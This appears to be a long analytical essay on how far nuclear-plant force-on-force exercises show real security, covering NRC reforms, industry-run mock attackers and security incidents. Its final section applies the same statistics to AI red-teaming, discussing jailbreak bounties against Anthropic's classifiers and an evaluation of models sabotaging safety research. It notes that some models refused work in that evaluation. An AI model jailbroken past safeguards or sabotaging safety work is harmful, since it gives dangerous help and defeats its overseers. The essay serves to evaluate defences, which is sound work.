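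If a plant would stop 95 per cent of attacks below the ceiling, and 80 per cent of real attacks would be below it, those attacks would contribute 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percentage points, to the plant's chance of success. The other 20 per cent of attacks could add between 0 points, if the guards stopped none of them, and 20 points, if they stopped them all. The total is therefore between 76 and 96 per cent.

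More exercises would not narrow this range, because it is already calculated as if the 95 per cent figure were exact. Its width depends on how many attacks the ceiling excludes.

| Share of real attacks below the ceiling | Lowest chance of stopping an attack | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 76% | 96% |
| 50% | 48% | 98% |

The true figure is probably not near the top of the range. Stronger attackers are usually harder to stop, so a plant that stops 95 per cent of attacks below the ceiling is unlikely to stop every attack above it.

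### Attackers who look for the weakest point

The formula gives an average, which suits dangers such as storms, whose course does not depend on the defences. Attackers can choose where and how to strike, so the average can overstate how well the defences would work against them.

Suppose a plant has ten possible approaches. Its guards would stop 98 per cent of attacks along each of nine approaches, but only 50 per cent along the tenth. If attackers picked an approach at random, the guards would stop 93 per cent of attacks. If attackers always found the weak approach, the guards would stop 50 per cent. If attackers found it half the time and otherwise chose at random, the guards would stop 72 per cent.

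Inspectors partly correct for this by also looking for the plant's weakest point when they write a scenario, but they can consider only attacks within the design basis threat. Real attackers may find that the weakest point is something the design basis threat leaves out.

Better defences against attacks below the ceiling may lead attackers to choose attacks above it. Suppose a plant stops 80 per cent of attacks below the ceiling and 30 per cent of those above it, and that one attack in five is above it. The plant then stops 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 70 per cent, of all attacks. Now suppose it improves its defences and stops 95 per cent of attacks below the ceiling, but attackers respond by making two attacks in five above it. The overall figure becomes 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 69 per cent. The exercise results would show a great improvement, but the plant would be no better at stopping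 the attacks it faced.

This example assumes that attackers can easily switch, but often they can't. A larger group with heavier weapons needs more money and recruits, and the police and intelligence services have more chances to discover it. Attackers also have to know or guess what the limits are, and the NRC keeps the details secret. It is therefore useful to stop attackers who have modest means, even if a few can do more.

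Attackers may also give up on nuclear plants altogether. Lyman cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that al-Qaeda operatives considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target but decided against it, partly because they wrongly believed that the airspace around it was protected. The case is evidence that a reputation for strong defences can deter attackers, and also that serious attackers have considered attacking from the air, a method above the ceiling.

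The NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, relies on deterrence when he defends the agency's cuts to security oversight. Camacho (2026), in *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*, quotes him as saying plants are "probably not the most attractive target" for someone who wants to harm America. Deterrence would reduce the number of attacks, but the formula leaves that number out because it assumes an attack has occurred, and exercises don't measure deterrence either. Nieh was speaking in March 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran. Deterring terrorists with guards and fences is different from deterring an enemy state, whose attacks licensees have no duty to defeat.

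### How a moving ceiling affects the failure rate

The later fall in failures is more impressive because the threat was tougher from 2003, provided that the mock attackers used what it allowed. But if the NRC lowers the limit on what attackers may use, or holds the mock attackers further below it, failures may become rarer without any improvement in the plants' defences.

Suppose guards lose 1 per cent of moderately difficult exercises and 10 per cent of very difficult ones. If three exercises in ten are very difficult, the overall failure rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 3.7 per cent. If inspectors stop using the very difficult scenarios, the rate drops to 1 per cent, even though the guards, the fences and the written design basis threat have not changed.

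### A cap on how demanding a scenario can be

In February 2026 NRC staff announced a change of this kind. They planned to adopt a scoring method that rates each scenario's complexity and sets a maximum score. The maximum would limit how many features of the design basis threat the mock attackers could combine against a plant's armed response. The industry would develop the method, and the NRC would check it before endorsing it.

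The Department of Energy already uses a scoring matrix for exercises at its own nuclear sites. A government working group recommended that the NRC adapt it. The group included officials from the NRC, the Department of Defense and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons.

The staff argued mainly for realism. They wanted to use intelligence to focus on the most probable features of an attack, and to avoid scenarios so complicated that the exercise became artificial. This concern is reasonable because the design basis threat lists capabilities that attackers might have, and a group that has one of them may not have the rest. A scenario that uses everything on the list could be much less likely than any single item on it.

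The staff also said that the cap would keep scenarios "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". But the NRC had already used that criterion to set the design basis threat, so applying it again to each scenario lowers the standard twice for the same reason. If the full design basis threat is more than a private force can reasonably defeat, the NRC should lower it openly, so that other agencies know what they have to cover. Otherwise, inspectors need a different reason to test plants against less than the full threat.

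The effect depends on where the NRC sets the maximum, which outsiders may never learn. The agency met the Nuclear Energy Institute to discuss the method on 24 March 2026, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026), and again on 22 April, according to another NRC notice. Both meetings were closed to the public, which is normal for security matters.

A cap also widens the range of possible success rates against real attacks. Suppose again that 80 per cent of real attacks would be within the design basis threat, but that exercises cover only three-quarters of these, or 60 per cent of all attacks. A 95 per cent success rate in exercises then accounts for 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 percentage points. The plant's chance of stopping a real attack could be from 57 to 97 per cent, compared with 76 to 96 per cent when exercises covered the full design basis threat.

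The staff acknowledged that people might perceive the exercises as no longer testing the full threat. That perception has some basis, because a maximum score serves no purpose unless it rules out some scenarios. The exercises could still cover the full threat over time if inspectors used different features at each visit. But with one exercise every three years, this could take decades at any one plant, and no exercise would show whether the guards could cope with many features together.

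### Tactics that guards no longer face in exercises

The staff also planned to stop using some tactics in live exercises because they are difficult to simulate accurately. The staff thought the simulations were often unrealistic and did not give the two sides a fair chance to engage each other. They also took a long time to prepare and had led to indeterminate results. The industry supported the change.

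The argument over which tactics belong in exercises goes back at least to a 2014 review of the programme. A working group then studied the mock attackers' tactics, and NRC staff considered comments from both the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Union of Concerned Scientists when assessing its findings.

A good reason to leave out a tactic that nobody can simulate properly is that the simulation may make the attackers' task far too easy. Inspectors would then learn little about the guards from a defeat, and the licensee might spend money correcting a weakness that does not exist. But real attackers might still find the tactic easy to use. Fairness is also an odd standard for choosing tactics, since they would prefer methods that gave the guards no fair chance to respond.

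Inspectors are supposed to use other security inspections to look for weaknesses that these tactics could exploit. They can check barriers, alarms and plans this way, but not how guards would react under attack. These inspections will also be shorter, because the staff's wider plan, most of which the commissioners approved in April, cuts security inspection at each plant from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

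The staff notified the commissioners of the scoring method and the change in tactics, but did not need their approval for either. Future changes may receive even less public attention. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary of the reforms, explains that the commissioners have decided to let the staff make most later changes to the inspection programme. The staff will report some of these changes in notes that the agency does not always publish.

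### From the NRC's attackers to the industry's

Lyman and the NRC disagree about whether the agency or the plant operators supplied the mock attackers under OSRE in the 1990s. In 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute set up a standing team of mock attackers and chose the security company Wackenhut to run it.

Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants the team would attack, as Wells told Congress in 2004. A Wackenhut company had supplied the guards in the compromised test at Y-12 in 2003. A win for the attackers would embarrass Wackenhut at a plant it guarded, but might help its business at a plant guarded by a competitor. This conflict of interest could have made exercises too easy at some plants and harder at others, making results difficult to compare.

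The NRC replied that it would design, run and evaluate the exercises itself, and that no team member could attack his or her home plant. In 2005, Congress required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

There are now two teams of mock attackers, according to a February 2026 background paper by Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff. The Nuclear Energy Institute manages one, and Entergy and NextEra, which own nuclear plants, manage the other. In October 2019 the commissioners agreed to allow more teams like these, so any licensee may now form its own with NRC approval.

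The staff call these teams independent. They are independent of the guards at the plant they attack, but not of the industry, because the people who manage them work for licensees or their trade association. A team could help the guards without breaking any rule by choosing a less obvious attack or advancing more slowly. This does not prove that the teams hold back. Their members train to the NRC's standards and may take pride in winning. But the published results cannot show whether the teams hold back, because weak attackers and strong guards both produce few failures.

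The advisers from US Special Operations Command know how to attack a defended site, and they are the most independent people involved because they have no stake in the result. They advise on scenarios and help the inspectors to oversee the mock attackers, check that the team is properly prepared, and look for conflicts of interest. They can recognise a half-hearted attack, but they do not lead the team.

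### Licensees as authors of the attack

On 2 April 2026 the NRC commissioners approved the staff's proposal to let licensees write the scenarios. Inspectors choose the targets and directions of attack, and the NRC must approve the scenario. A licensee that accepts also writes the attackers' detailed mission and the controllers' instructions. If it declines, the NRC writes the scenario as before.

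Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, defended the change in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said involving licensees would add realism because they "know their facilities better than we do". He also said the agency was not giving up control, because it would still choose the target.

The staff had modelled the arrangement partly on emergency exercises, in which licensees write the accident scenario and the NRC evaluates their response. Accidents are not designed to exploit gaps in the emergency plan, so a licensee can write a realistic one without thinking like an opponent. The writer of an attack, however, has to find and exploit the plant's worst weakness, and a licensee that knows of such a weakness has good reason to correct it quietly before the exercise. The correction would make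 the plant safer, but the exercise would then test the defence only against attacks that the licensee already knew how to stop.

The staff expected some disagreements while licensees were writing their scenarios, and said the agency would need new guidance and training to handle them. The industry has its own document on settling disputes over scenarios. In May 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the agency to review a revised version free of charge, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to the Nuclear Energy Institute’s Request for a Fee Exemption*.

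### Exercises run by the licensee

The commissioners made a larger change in the same decision. After the 2026–2028 inspection cycle, the NRC will stop conducting exercises and will instead observe a single exercise run by each licensee. The staff must describe their transition plan by June 2028.

| | 1990s | 2004–2025 | 2026–2028 | After 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the attackers | The NRC, according to Lyman; plant operators, according to the NRC | Industry-managed teams | Industry-managed teams | Probably the licensee |
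| Who writes the scenario | The NRC | The NRC | The licensee, with NRC approval, or the NRC | Probably the licensee |
| Who supplies the laser equipment | Mostly not used | The NRC | The NRC | Probably the licensee |
| Who conducts the exercise | The NRC | The NRC | The NRC | The licensee |

The last column is partly uncertain because the staff have not yet written the plan. However, the commissioners told them to prepare for "moving away from" the laser equipment the NRC provides and the mock adversary forces it now uses.

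The staff's background paper lists three protections against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios developed by the NRC. Licensee-run exercises lack all three. Scenarios written by licensees already weaken the third protection, and the other two will end after 2028 unless the plan replaces them.

The equipment may also be a practical problem. The staff examined whether licensees could use their own laser gear in NRC exercises and found that it varied too much in safety and capability. They dropped the idea after the Nuclear Energy Institute said the industry would rather keep using the NRC's equipment than develop voluntary standards. If licensees use their own gear after 2028, laser hits may not be comparable between plants.

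The industry had asked for this outcome. In March 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that licensees write scenarios for exercises that the NRC would still lead. In July it recommended that the NRC hand leadership of exercises at operating plants to licensees and focus on "credible threats and tactics". In September it repeated this recommendation and offered an alternative if the NRC refused: licensees would write the scenarios, with NRC approval and a limit on complexity. The NRC adopted the alternative for 2026–2028 and licensee-led exercises for the years after.

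The industry argues that licensees have the expertise and that a less adversarial system would lead to better defences. Its representatives told the staff they wanted "a more constructive oversight model" that emphasised improvements to protective strategies. Licensees already have to hold their own exercises every year, and a company that wants to protect an expensive reactor has its own reasons to make them demanding. This argument is strongest when the purpose is to find faults, and much weaker when the NRC wants to certify a defence, because the licensee then benefits from an easy test.

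In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman called the future exercises "a stage-managed event" comparable to professional wrestling. He said the NRC would only be able to observe passively. Under the existing procedure for licensee-run exercises, inspectors do more than observe. They check that the scenario realistically challenges the protective strategy, uses credible tactics and avoids unnecessary artificiality. But they cannot send in their own attackers if they think the licensee's are too weak.

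The staff had not recommended the move or, as Lyman points out, even included it as an option in their paper to the commissioners. The commissioners gave no reasons in their memorandum, but they asked for a plan that drew on experience from 2026 to 2028. In his vote on the wider reforms, Nieh called the oversight programme "a living program" that the agency could adjust to trends in licensees' performance. Such trends would be harder to spot if each licensee ran its exercises in its own way.

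*Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public explanation, gives little idea of how large the change is. It describes licensees' larger role in developing scenarios and stresses that the NRC keeps the power to review and approve them, but it omits the plan to stop conducting exercises after 2028.

Guards may also have less practice by then. The rule proposed in June 2026 would require each guard to take part in a full exercise every three years instead of every year, and would cut the number of smaller tactical drills from four a year to two. Each licensee would still hold at least one full exercise a year. The NRC justifies the change by saying that full exercises use more resources than any other form of training and that guard forces have consistently shown they can maintain their skills. Part of the evidence that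 they can comes from the exercises the NRC now plans to stop conducting.

### Whether the law allows it

The dispute over the statute concerns Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 2005. Under this section, "the Commission shall conduct security evaluations" at least once every three years, and these must include force-on-force exercises. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the NRC must mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

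Lyman calls the industry's request "legally dubious" and says that licensee-run exercises would create conflicts of interest that violate the NRC's mandate. The history supports his reading. Before the September 2001 attacks, the industry had proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed, and the agency was preparing to accept. The attacks stopped that plan, and Congress then passed a law that made the NRC responsible for the evaluations and required it to deal with conflicts of interest. That law seems unlikely to permit the same arrangement.

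The NRC has a possible answer in the wording of the law, which requires it to conduct an evaluation that includes an exercise but does not clearly state who must run the exercise. An inspector who watches a licensee's exercise and judges the defence is arguably conducting an evaluation. The law also requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest only as the Commission "determines to be necessary and appropriate", which leaves it considerable discretion.

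The NRC's lawyers reviewed the staff's paper in January 2026 and had no legal objection. But the paper proposed that the NRC keep conducting the exercises, so their review does not settle whether the agency may stop. The NRC's legal position will be stronger if its plan for 2028 includes attackers whom the licensee does not control and a scenario that the licensee did not write. If the licensee supplies both, the NRC will have to explain what it has done to mitigate the conflict of interest.

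## Evidence from outside the exercises

Force-on-force exercises alone cannot show whether guards who win them would also win a real fight, because every exercise takes place under similar artificial conditions. A real attack would be a better test, but no armed team is publicly known to have assaulted an operating US nuclear power plant. Department of Energy officials told GAO in 2006 that they had trouble finding terrorist attacks anywhere in the world that resembled a ground assault on such a site.

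The lack of attacks is only weak evidence of good defences, since a badly defended plant also has a clean record if nobody attacks it. Other evidence has to come from changes to the test, what licensees have built, and security lapses outside exercises.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations for the fall in failures predict different results when conditions change.

| Change | If defences really improved | If guards learned the test | If the mock attackers are too limited |
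|---|---|---|---|
| New attackers, same limits | Few extra failures | More failures, at least at first | Few extra failures |
| New kinds of scenario, same limits | Few extra failures | More failures | Few extra failures |
| No advance notice | Few extra failures | More failures | Few extra failures |
| Higher limits on the attackers | Some extra failures | More failures if the new attacks are unfamiliar | Many more failures |
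| Inspections without a mock attack | Fewer weaknesses | Little change | No clear prediction |

These predictions are rough. A plant with improved defences, such as excellent fences, would still do worse without advance notice if its guards dozed off on quiet nights. A more skilled team of attackers would also win more often, whichever explanation was right.

### What happened when the test changed

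The NRC has changed the test several times, but the public figures do not allow outsiders to separate the explanations.

Plants rarely lost after full exercises against the tougher threat began in 2004, which suggests they could beat more than the weaker attackers of the past. But licensees had 18 months to prepare for the new limits, so the results mainly show that they could strengthen their defences to meet a threat they knew about in advance.

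Attackers who exceeded the design basis threat would have provided a better test. According to GAO, the NRC's commissioners approved an option to hold exercises with such attackers, but it was voluntary and open only to licensees that had clearly won the first two exercises of an inspection. The NRC's *Annual Report for Calendar Year 2007*, which covers the whole first round, gives no results for these exercises, so outsiders cannot tell whether any licensee volunteered.

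The standing team of mock attackers was introduced at the same time as the tougher threat, so the annual totals cannot separate the team's effect from the threat's. The totals also do not show which of today's two teams took part in each exercise, so they cannot be used to compare how guards perform against each team.

The pandemic interrupted the exercises long enough that guards might have lost some of what they had learned. Plants failed two of about 82 exercises in 2018 and 2019 (2.4 per cent) and three of 50 in 2021 and 2022 (6 per cent). If the risk of failure had not changed, there would still have been more than a 25 per cent chance that at least three of those five failures came after the break. Even a definite rise in the failure rate would be hard to interpret, because guards who miss practice may lose both skills they would need in a real attack and tricks that work only in exercises.

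### What licensees have built since 2001

The Nuclear Energy Institute told GAO that plants had spent over $1.2 billion on security improvements between September 2001 and the 2006 audit. That is about $18 million per site.

The industry also says it employs more than 5,000 guards, about 75 per site, according to the Congressional Research Service. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, so a typical site would have about 18 guards on duty at a time. NRC rules require at least ten armed responders. Until 2009, ten was the normal number, but the agency could accept as few as five. Without a matching industry figure for the 1990s, we can't tell from these numbers how much the guard force has grown.

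GAO's auditors saw many of the improvements when they visited four sites. All four had added cameras, patrols, obstacles and bullet-resistant firing positions, raised the minimum number of guards on duty, and built a second ring of vehicle barriers further from the reactor. Security specialists travelling with the auditors suggested some changes, such as removing curtains that blocked a guard's view, but found no sign that the sites were unable to defend themselves against the design basis threat. But they did not test the defences, and four sites cannot represent the whole industry.

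This is good evidence that plants did more than learn to pass the exercises, since a heavy concrete block will also stop a truck in a real attack. It is weaker evidence that the plants could stop attackers who exceed the design basis threat (DBT), because that threat determined what most licensees built. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself was "essentially limited to how similar such an attack would be to the DBT". A few licensees went further. One added sensors around its outer land, though the NRC did not require them, and these could give earlier warning of attackers of any strength.

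Security equipment can look better than it performs, so a visual inspection can miss problems that exercises expose. At the site that later spent $37 million on improvements, GAO found that the security measures "appeared impressive" and resembled those at other plants, but at least some of the mock attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises.

Lyman sees an improvement since the 1990s, which carries some weight because critics seldom volunteer anything in favour of the agency they criticise. But he mentions it while discussing exercise results, so it may not be independent evidence. He is more cautious about real ground assaults, writing that plants became "somewhat better prepared" for a few years after September 2001. He thinks the NRC has undone some of that progress over the past decade.

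### What other inspections found

The NRC also conducts baseline inspections, which regularly check access control, training, equipment and the like. They do not involve a mock attack, so guards cannot do better in them by learning how the attackers behave.

In 2007, 83 of the 177 security inspections other than force-on-force inspections (47 per cent) led to findings. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* reports that inspectors found problems in 80 of 195 baseline inspections (41 per cent) in 2014. Chance could easily explain a drop of that size. The 2007 total also includes special NRC inspections prompted by particular problems, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

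These inspections therefore provide little evidence that security improved much between 2007 and 2014. They cannot show whether it improved between the 1990s and 2004, when most of the fall in exercise failures occurred. The rate of findings could also have stayed steady despite progress if inspectors became stricter or the rules more demanding.

For 2014, the same article reports one failure to protect a target set in 23 exercises. The 23 were probably inspections rather than individual exercises, since the NRC carried out 23 inspections in both 2012 and 2013. Either way, the result is similar to those of the previous two years.

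### Inattentive guards at Peach Bottom

In September 2007, NRC staff saw a video of inattentive guards at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A New York television station also broadcast the video. An inspection later that month confirmed that several guards had been inattentive more than once.

The NRC gave the plant's owner, Exelon, a White finding, one grade above Green, for failing to keep the minimum number of responders available and to maintain a programme for observing employees' behaviour. The NRC later proposed a $65,000 fine. Exelon ended its contracts with Wackenhut, which supplied the guards.

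An exercise would probably not have caught guards sleeping, because guards who expect an attack have good reason to stay awake. Peach Bottom's guards must have faced mock attackers in the first round of exercises, but even a perfect result would not have shown how they behaved on a quiet shift.

Other routine measures also missed the problem. At the end of 2007, every licensee in the country reported Green on all three of the NRC's security performance indicators, which covered protective equipment, personnel screening and fitness for duty, including drug testing. Video evidence forced the NRC to act. John Dingell, who chaired the House committee overseeing the agency, accused it of ignoring credible allegations and failing to protect the whistleblower.

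The NRC concluded that the lapses had not significantly degraded the plant's security programme. This may be right, since other guards were on duty and a sleeping guard can wake up. But having too few responders available makes the first minutes of an attack more dangerous, and those minutes often determine whether guards can reach their positions in time.

One plant cannot show how common the problem was. The NRC carried out seven such special inspections in 2007, on subjects that included inattentive guards, poor searches and the upkeep of intrusion detectors, but it did not say how many concerned each subject.

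### The intrusion at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons site. They cut through several fences, reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, and defaced it with paint and human blood. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year, several times what the average power plant had spent on security improvements in the years after 2001.

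The alarms worked, but the people and equipment that should have confirmed the intrusion did not. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes a series of failures:

- a fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months;
- one guard failed to notice the intruders although his camera showed them;
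- another silenced an alarm without looking outside;
- guards who heard the intruders hammering on the wall took them for maintenance workers;
- the first guard to arrive did not draw his weapon or secure the area.

Frequent false alarms may have made the guards complacent. Managers knew equipment repairs were late but relied on stopgaps, such as sending a guard to check what a camera could not show.

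Little of this had appeared in the site's official ratings. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Y–12 Intrusion* (2013), the record of a hearing that September, Representative Loretta Sanchez said that the company managing Y-12 had received an "excellent" rating for security in fiscal year 2011. The rating contributed to a $51 million incentive payment. She added that the company had drafted the evaluation itself and that government officials had only reviewed it. The Inspector General similarly found that favourable quarterly reports from the government's site office were based on the contractors' assessments of their own work.

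Huotari (2013), in *Y-12 evaluation*, reports that the company received an unsatisfactory mark for its security performance after the break-in. The broken camera and the backlog of repairs existed before the activists arrived, so the new rating reflected problems that the old system could have found.

A more independent check had also missed them. In May 2012, DOE's own security office assessed the alarm system and found it very likely to detect intruders. This was accurate, because the alarms did go off, but the assessment did not cover how the guards would respond.

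A force-on-force exercise might have revealed some of these weaknesses. It tests the whole chain from alarm to response, and inspectors touring the site beforehand might have asked about the broken camera. But the company would have had time to repair it, and guards expecting an attack would have been much less likely to blame the noise on maintenance workers. Y-12's guards also had a history of seeing tests in advance. After the break-in, an inspector discovered a leak when he found a copy of the next day's test in the patrol vehicle of the official escorting him, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General.

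The intrusion shows how badly a site can perform on an ordinary night while its paperwork looks good. That is a reason to be careful about the NRC's plan to rely on exercises that licensees run themselves, although NRC inspectors would at least watch those exercises in person. The intrusion does not show that armed thieves could have taken the uranium. The activists never entered the building, which had strong defences of its own, and guards might have reacted faster to gunfire. Under the NRC's scoring for power plants, the defenders would not have lost, because the intruders did not destroy a target set.

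### An armed break-in and suspected sabotage

In November 2007, armed men broke into Pelindaba, a South African nuclear research site that stored highly enriched uranium from the country's former weapons programme. According to press accounts, four of them got through an electrified fence, entered the emergency control centre and shot an employee. They escaped after about 45 minutes. A second group exchanged fire with guards elsewhere on the site and fled. The attackers took no uranium, and their purpose remains unclear.

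At Pelindaba, the perimeter defences failed to keep the attackers out, and the guards did not stop them from leaving. Force-on-force exercises test both detection and response, so a demanding one might have exposed these weaknesses. Many people suspected that someone inside the site had helped the attackers, and an exercise would have been less likely to reveal that. Pelindaba was outside the NRC's programme, so the break-in is not a case of a site passing an NRC exercise and then failing against real attackers. It does show that coordinated armed groups sometimes attack nuclear sites.

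In August 2014, someone drained the lubricating oil from the turbine of the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in Belgium, in a suspected act of sabotage that involved no assault. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically, without releasing radiation. It stayed out of service for more than four months. Investigators suspected an insider, but the authorities have not publicly identified who did it.

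Guards and fences could not have stopped an employee who already had permission to be there. The plant had failed to control what trusted staff could do alone, which a mock assault does not test. The turbine would not normally be in a target set, because reactors can cool their fuel without it. A plant could therefore pass an exercise while an insider could still cause very expensive damage, though not necessarily a release of radiation.

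The US exercises that GAO watched simulated a passive insider, who supplies information but takes no part in the attack. The design basis threat also covers an active insider. In 2003 the industry told the NRC that it had found no cost-effective defence against an active, violent insider. The commissioners kept the active insider in the threat but accepted that screening and monitoring employees could make such an insider less likely. That monitoring included the behaviour observation programme that had lapsed at Peach Bottom, and the exercises provide no evidence of how well such monitoring works.

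All four cases became public because something went wrong. They show several ways security can fail without an exercise revealing it, but not how often this happens. Finding that out would require regular checks of ordinary performance, including on days when nothing goes wrong.

### Covert tests at airports

In June 2015, news reports said that US airport screeners had failed 95 per cent of undercover tests in which investigators tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints. Power Magazine compared this with the one failure at nuclear plants in 2014. It acknowledged that the testing methods differed, but called the plants' results "far better" and said they should reassure the public.

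Comparing force-on-force exercises with tests of airport screeners is misleading because the two measure different things. An airport screener has a short time to find one hidden object among the belongings of many passengers, most of them harmless. Guards at a nuclear plant face an obvious armed attack, and can lose several engagements and still pass if they keep the attackers from reaching the last component of a target set. The guards also knew roughly when to expect an attack, while the screeners had no warning.

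Layers of defence alone can produce a large gap between the share of attacks that one layer stops and the share that the whole plant stops. If a plant had five independent layers and each stopped half of the attacks that reached it, the plant would stop 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. That figure would be too high if the layers could all fail for the same reason, such as a tired shift. The airport figure describes a single layer, so it would be fairer to compare it with undercover tests of the searches at a plant's gate.

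The 95 per cent figure also cannot show how much advance notice matters, because the screeners might have missed most of the objects even if they had known a test was coming. To measure the effect of notice, investigators would have to test the same screeners with and without a warning, using the same hidden objects.

The airport tests do show that unannounced checks can expose very poor performance in a security system that operates every day. Such checks are practical at airports because an investigator with a fake bomb is unlikely to be shot. A surprise mock assault on a nuclear plant would be far too dangerous, but inspectors could test parts of the defence without warning. For example, they could trigger a perimeter alarm and time how long the guards took to find the cause. This step failed at Y-12, and testing it would not require anyone to climb a fence or carry a weapon.

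Small checks would also produce more data. A plant that passed 20 a year for three years would have 60 passes. If the checks were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on its chance of failing one would be about 5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent after a single successful exercise. The result would apply only to the alarm response, so inspectors would still need full exercises to see whether the guards could win the fight that followed. They would also have to vary when and where they ran the checks, or guards could learn to recognise those too.

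## Red-team results as evidence of AI security

AI companies also stage mock attacks on their products and cite the results as evidence of security. In these exercises, called red-teaming, people or programs look for weaknesses in an AI system. The companies tend to report how many hours the attackers tried and that few or none succeeded. As with a plant's pass, this is reassuring only if the attackers would probably have found a serious weakness had there been one.

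Many of these tests target safeguards, the measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Other tests examine the model's own behaviour, such as whether it lies or breaks rules while working on a task alone.

AI developers, like the NRC, use red-team tests both to find faults and to certify a defence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help to "validate safety claims" and "protect against blind spots".

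### What zero successes rule out

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a large test of this kind. The defence it describes uses separate AI filters to check what users send to the model and what it sends back. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

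The formula for a run of passes also applies to red-team results. If none of 183 attackers succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of such attackers who would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/183), or 1.6 per cent. The bound for a plant with two passes is 78 per cent.

But the 1.6 per cent success rate applies only to attackers like those who took part, who spent about 16 hours on average. It is also a rate per attacker, and a popular AI system may face thousands of attackers. If 10,000 similar people attacked the prototype, about 160 would succeed at that rate.

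The bound also depends on what the tester counts. If a test records no successes in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one success per 1,000 hours. Counting individual messages instead of hours would give a tighter bound, but messages from the same person are not independent, because each attempt builds on the last.

Anthropic also ran an automated test of an updated version, using 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Without the filters, 86 per cent of the prompts worked, and with them 4.4 per cent did. With so many prompts, the margin of error on the 4.4 per cent is only about 0.4 percentage points, but it applies to this set of prompts, and real attackers will write others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, similarly says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very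 difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

Some tests find no problem but had little chance of finding one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, checked whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused some of the work. A refusal is like an indeterminate exercise because it does not show what the model would have done if it had accepted the task.

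### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack its defence for a week. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions related to chemical weapons in detail. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days. Four people did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

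The defence could have been equally strong in this test and the earlier one. If one attacker in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 will find none 58 per cent of the time.

The length of the test mattered as much as the number of attackers. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported a second clean record. All four successes came in the last two days, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if successes were equally likely on any day, so the attackers' chances probably improved as the challenge went on. This was partly because working through eight questions takes time, and perhaps also because Anthropic added cash prizes on the third day. Real attackers don't have a deadline, and imposing one in a test limits the attackers just as a ban on certain weapons does.

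In other respects, Anthropic gave the attackers more help than they would normally get. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and closed gaps as they appeared. By contrast, the mock attackers at a nuclear plant never get more help than the design basis threat allows.

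Studies have found that other defences do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of attacks. In November 2026, UK AISI similarly reported that a test of an AI monitoring system can be misleading depending on which attack strategy it uses.

### Counting breaks or measuring effort

The number of successes in the public challenge depends on the scoring rule. Anthropic credited one participant (0.3 per cent) with a universal jailbreak and described another's as borderline. Two more got answers to all eight questions by methods that did not meet its definition of a universal jailbreak. Counting all four gives a success rate of 1.2 per cent.

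The participant count also seems to leave out anyone who tried the challenge but didn't pass the first question. Anthropic gives a total of 339 participants, and its chart shows the same number passing that question. Leaving these people out would make the success rate look higher than it was.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the earlier bounty had asked only for a universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. His objection is fair, because someone who wants one dangerous answer does not need a method that yields ten. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it could help a user through a whole project, but a report that counts only universal jailbreaks has the same flaw as an exercise rating that leaves out a partly destroyed target set.

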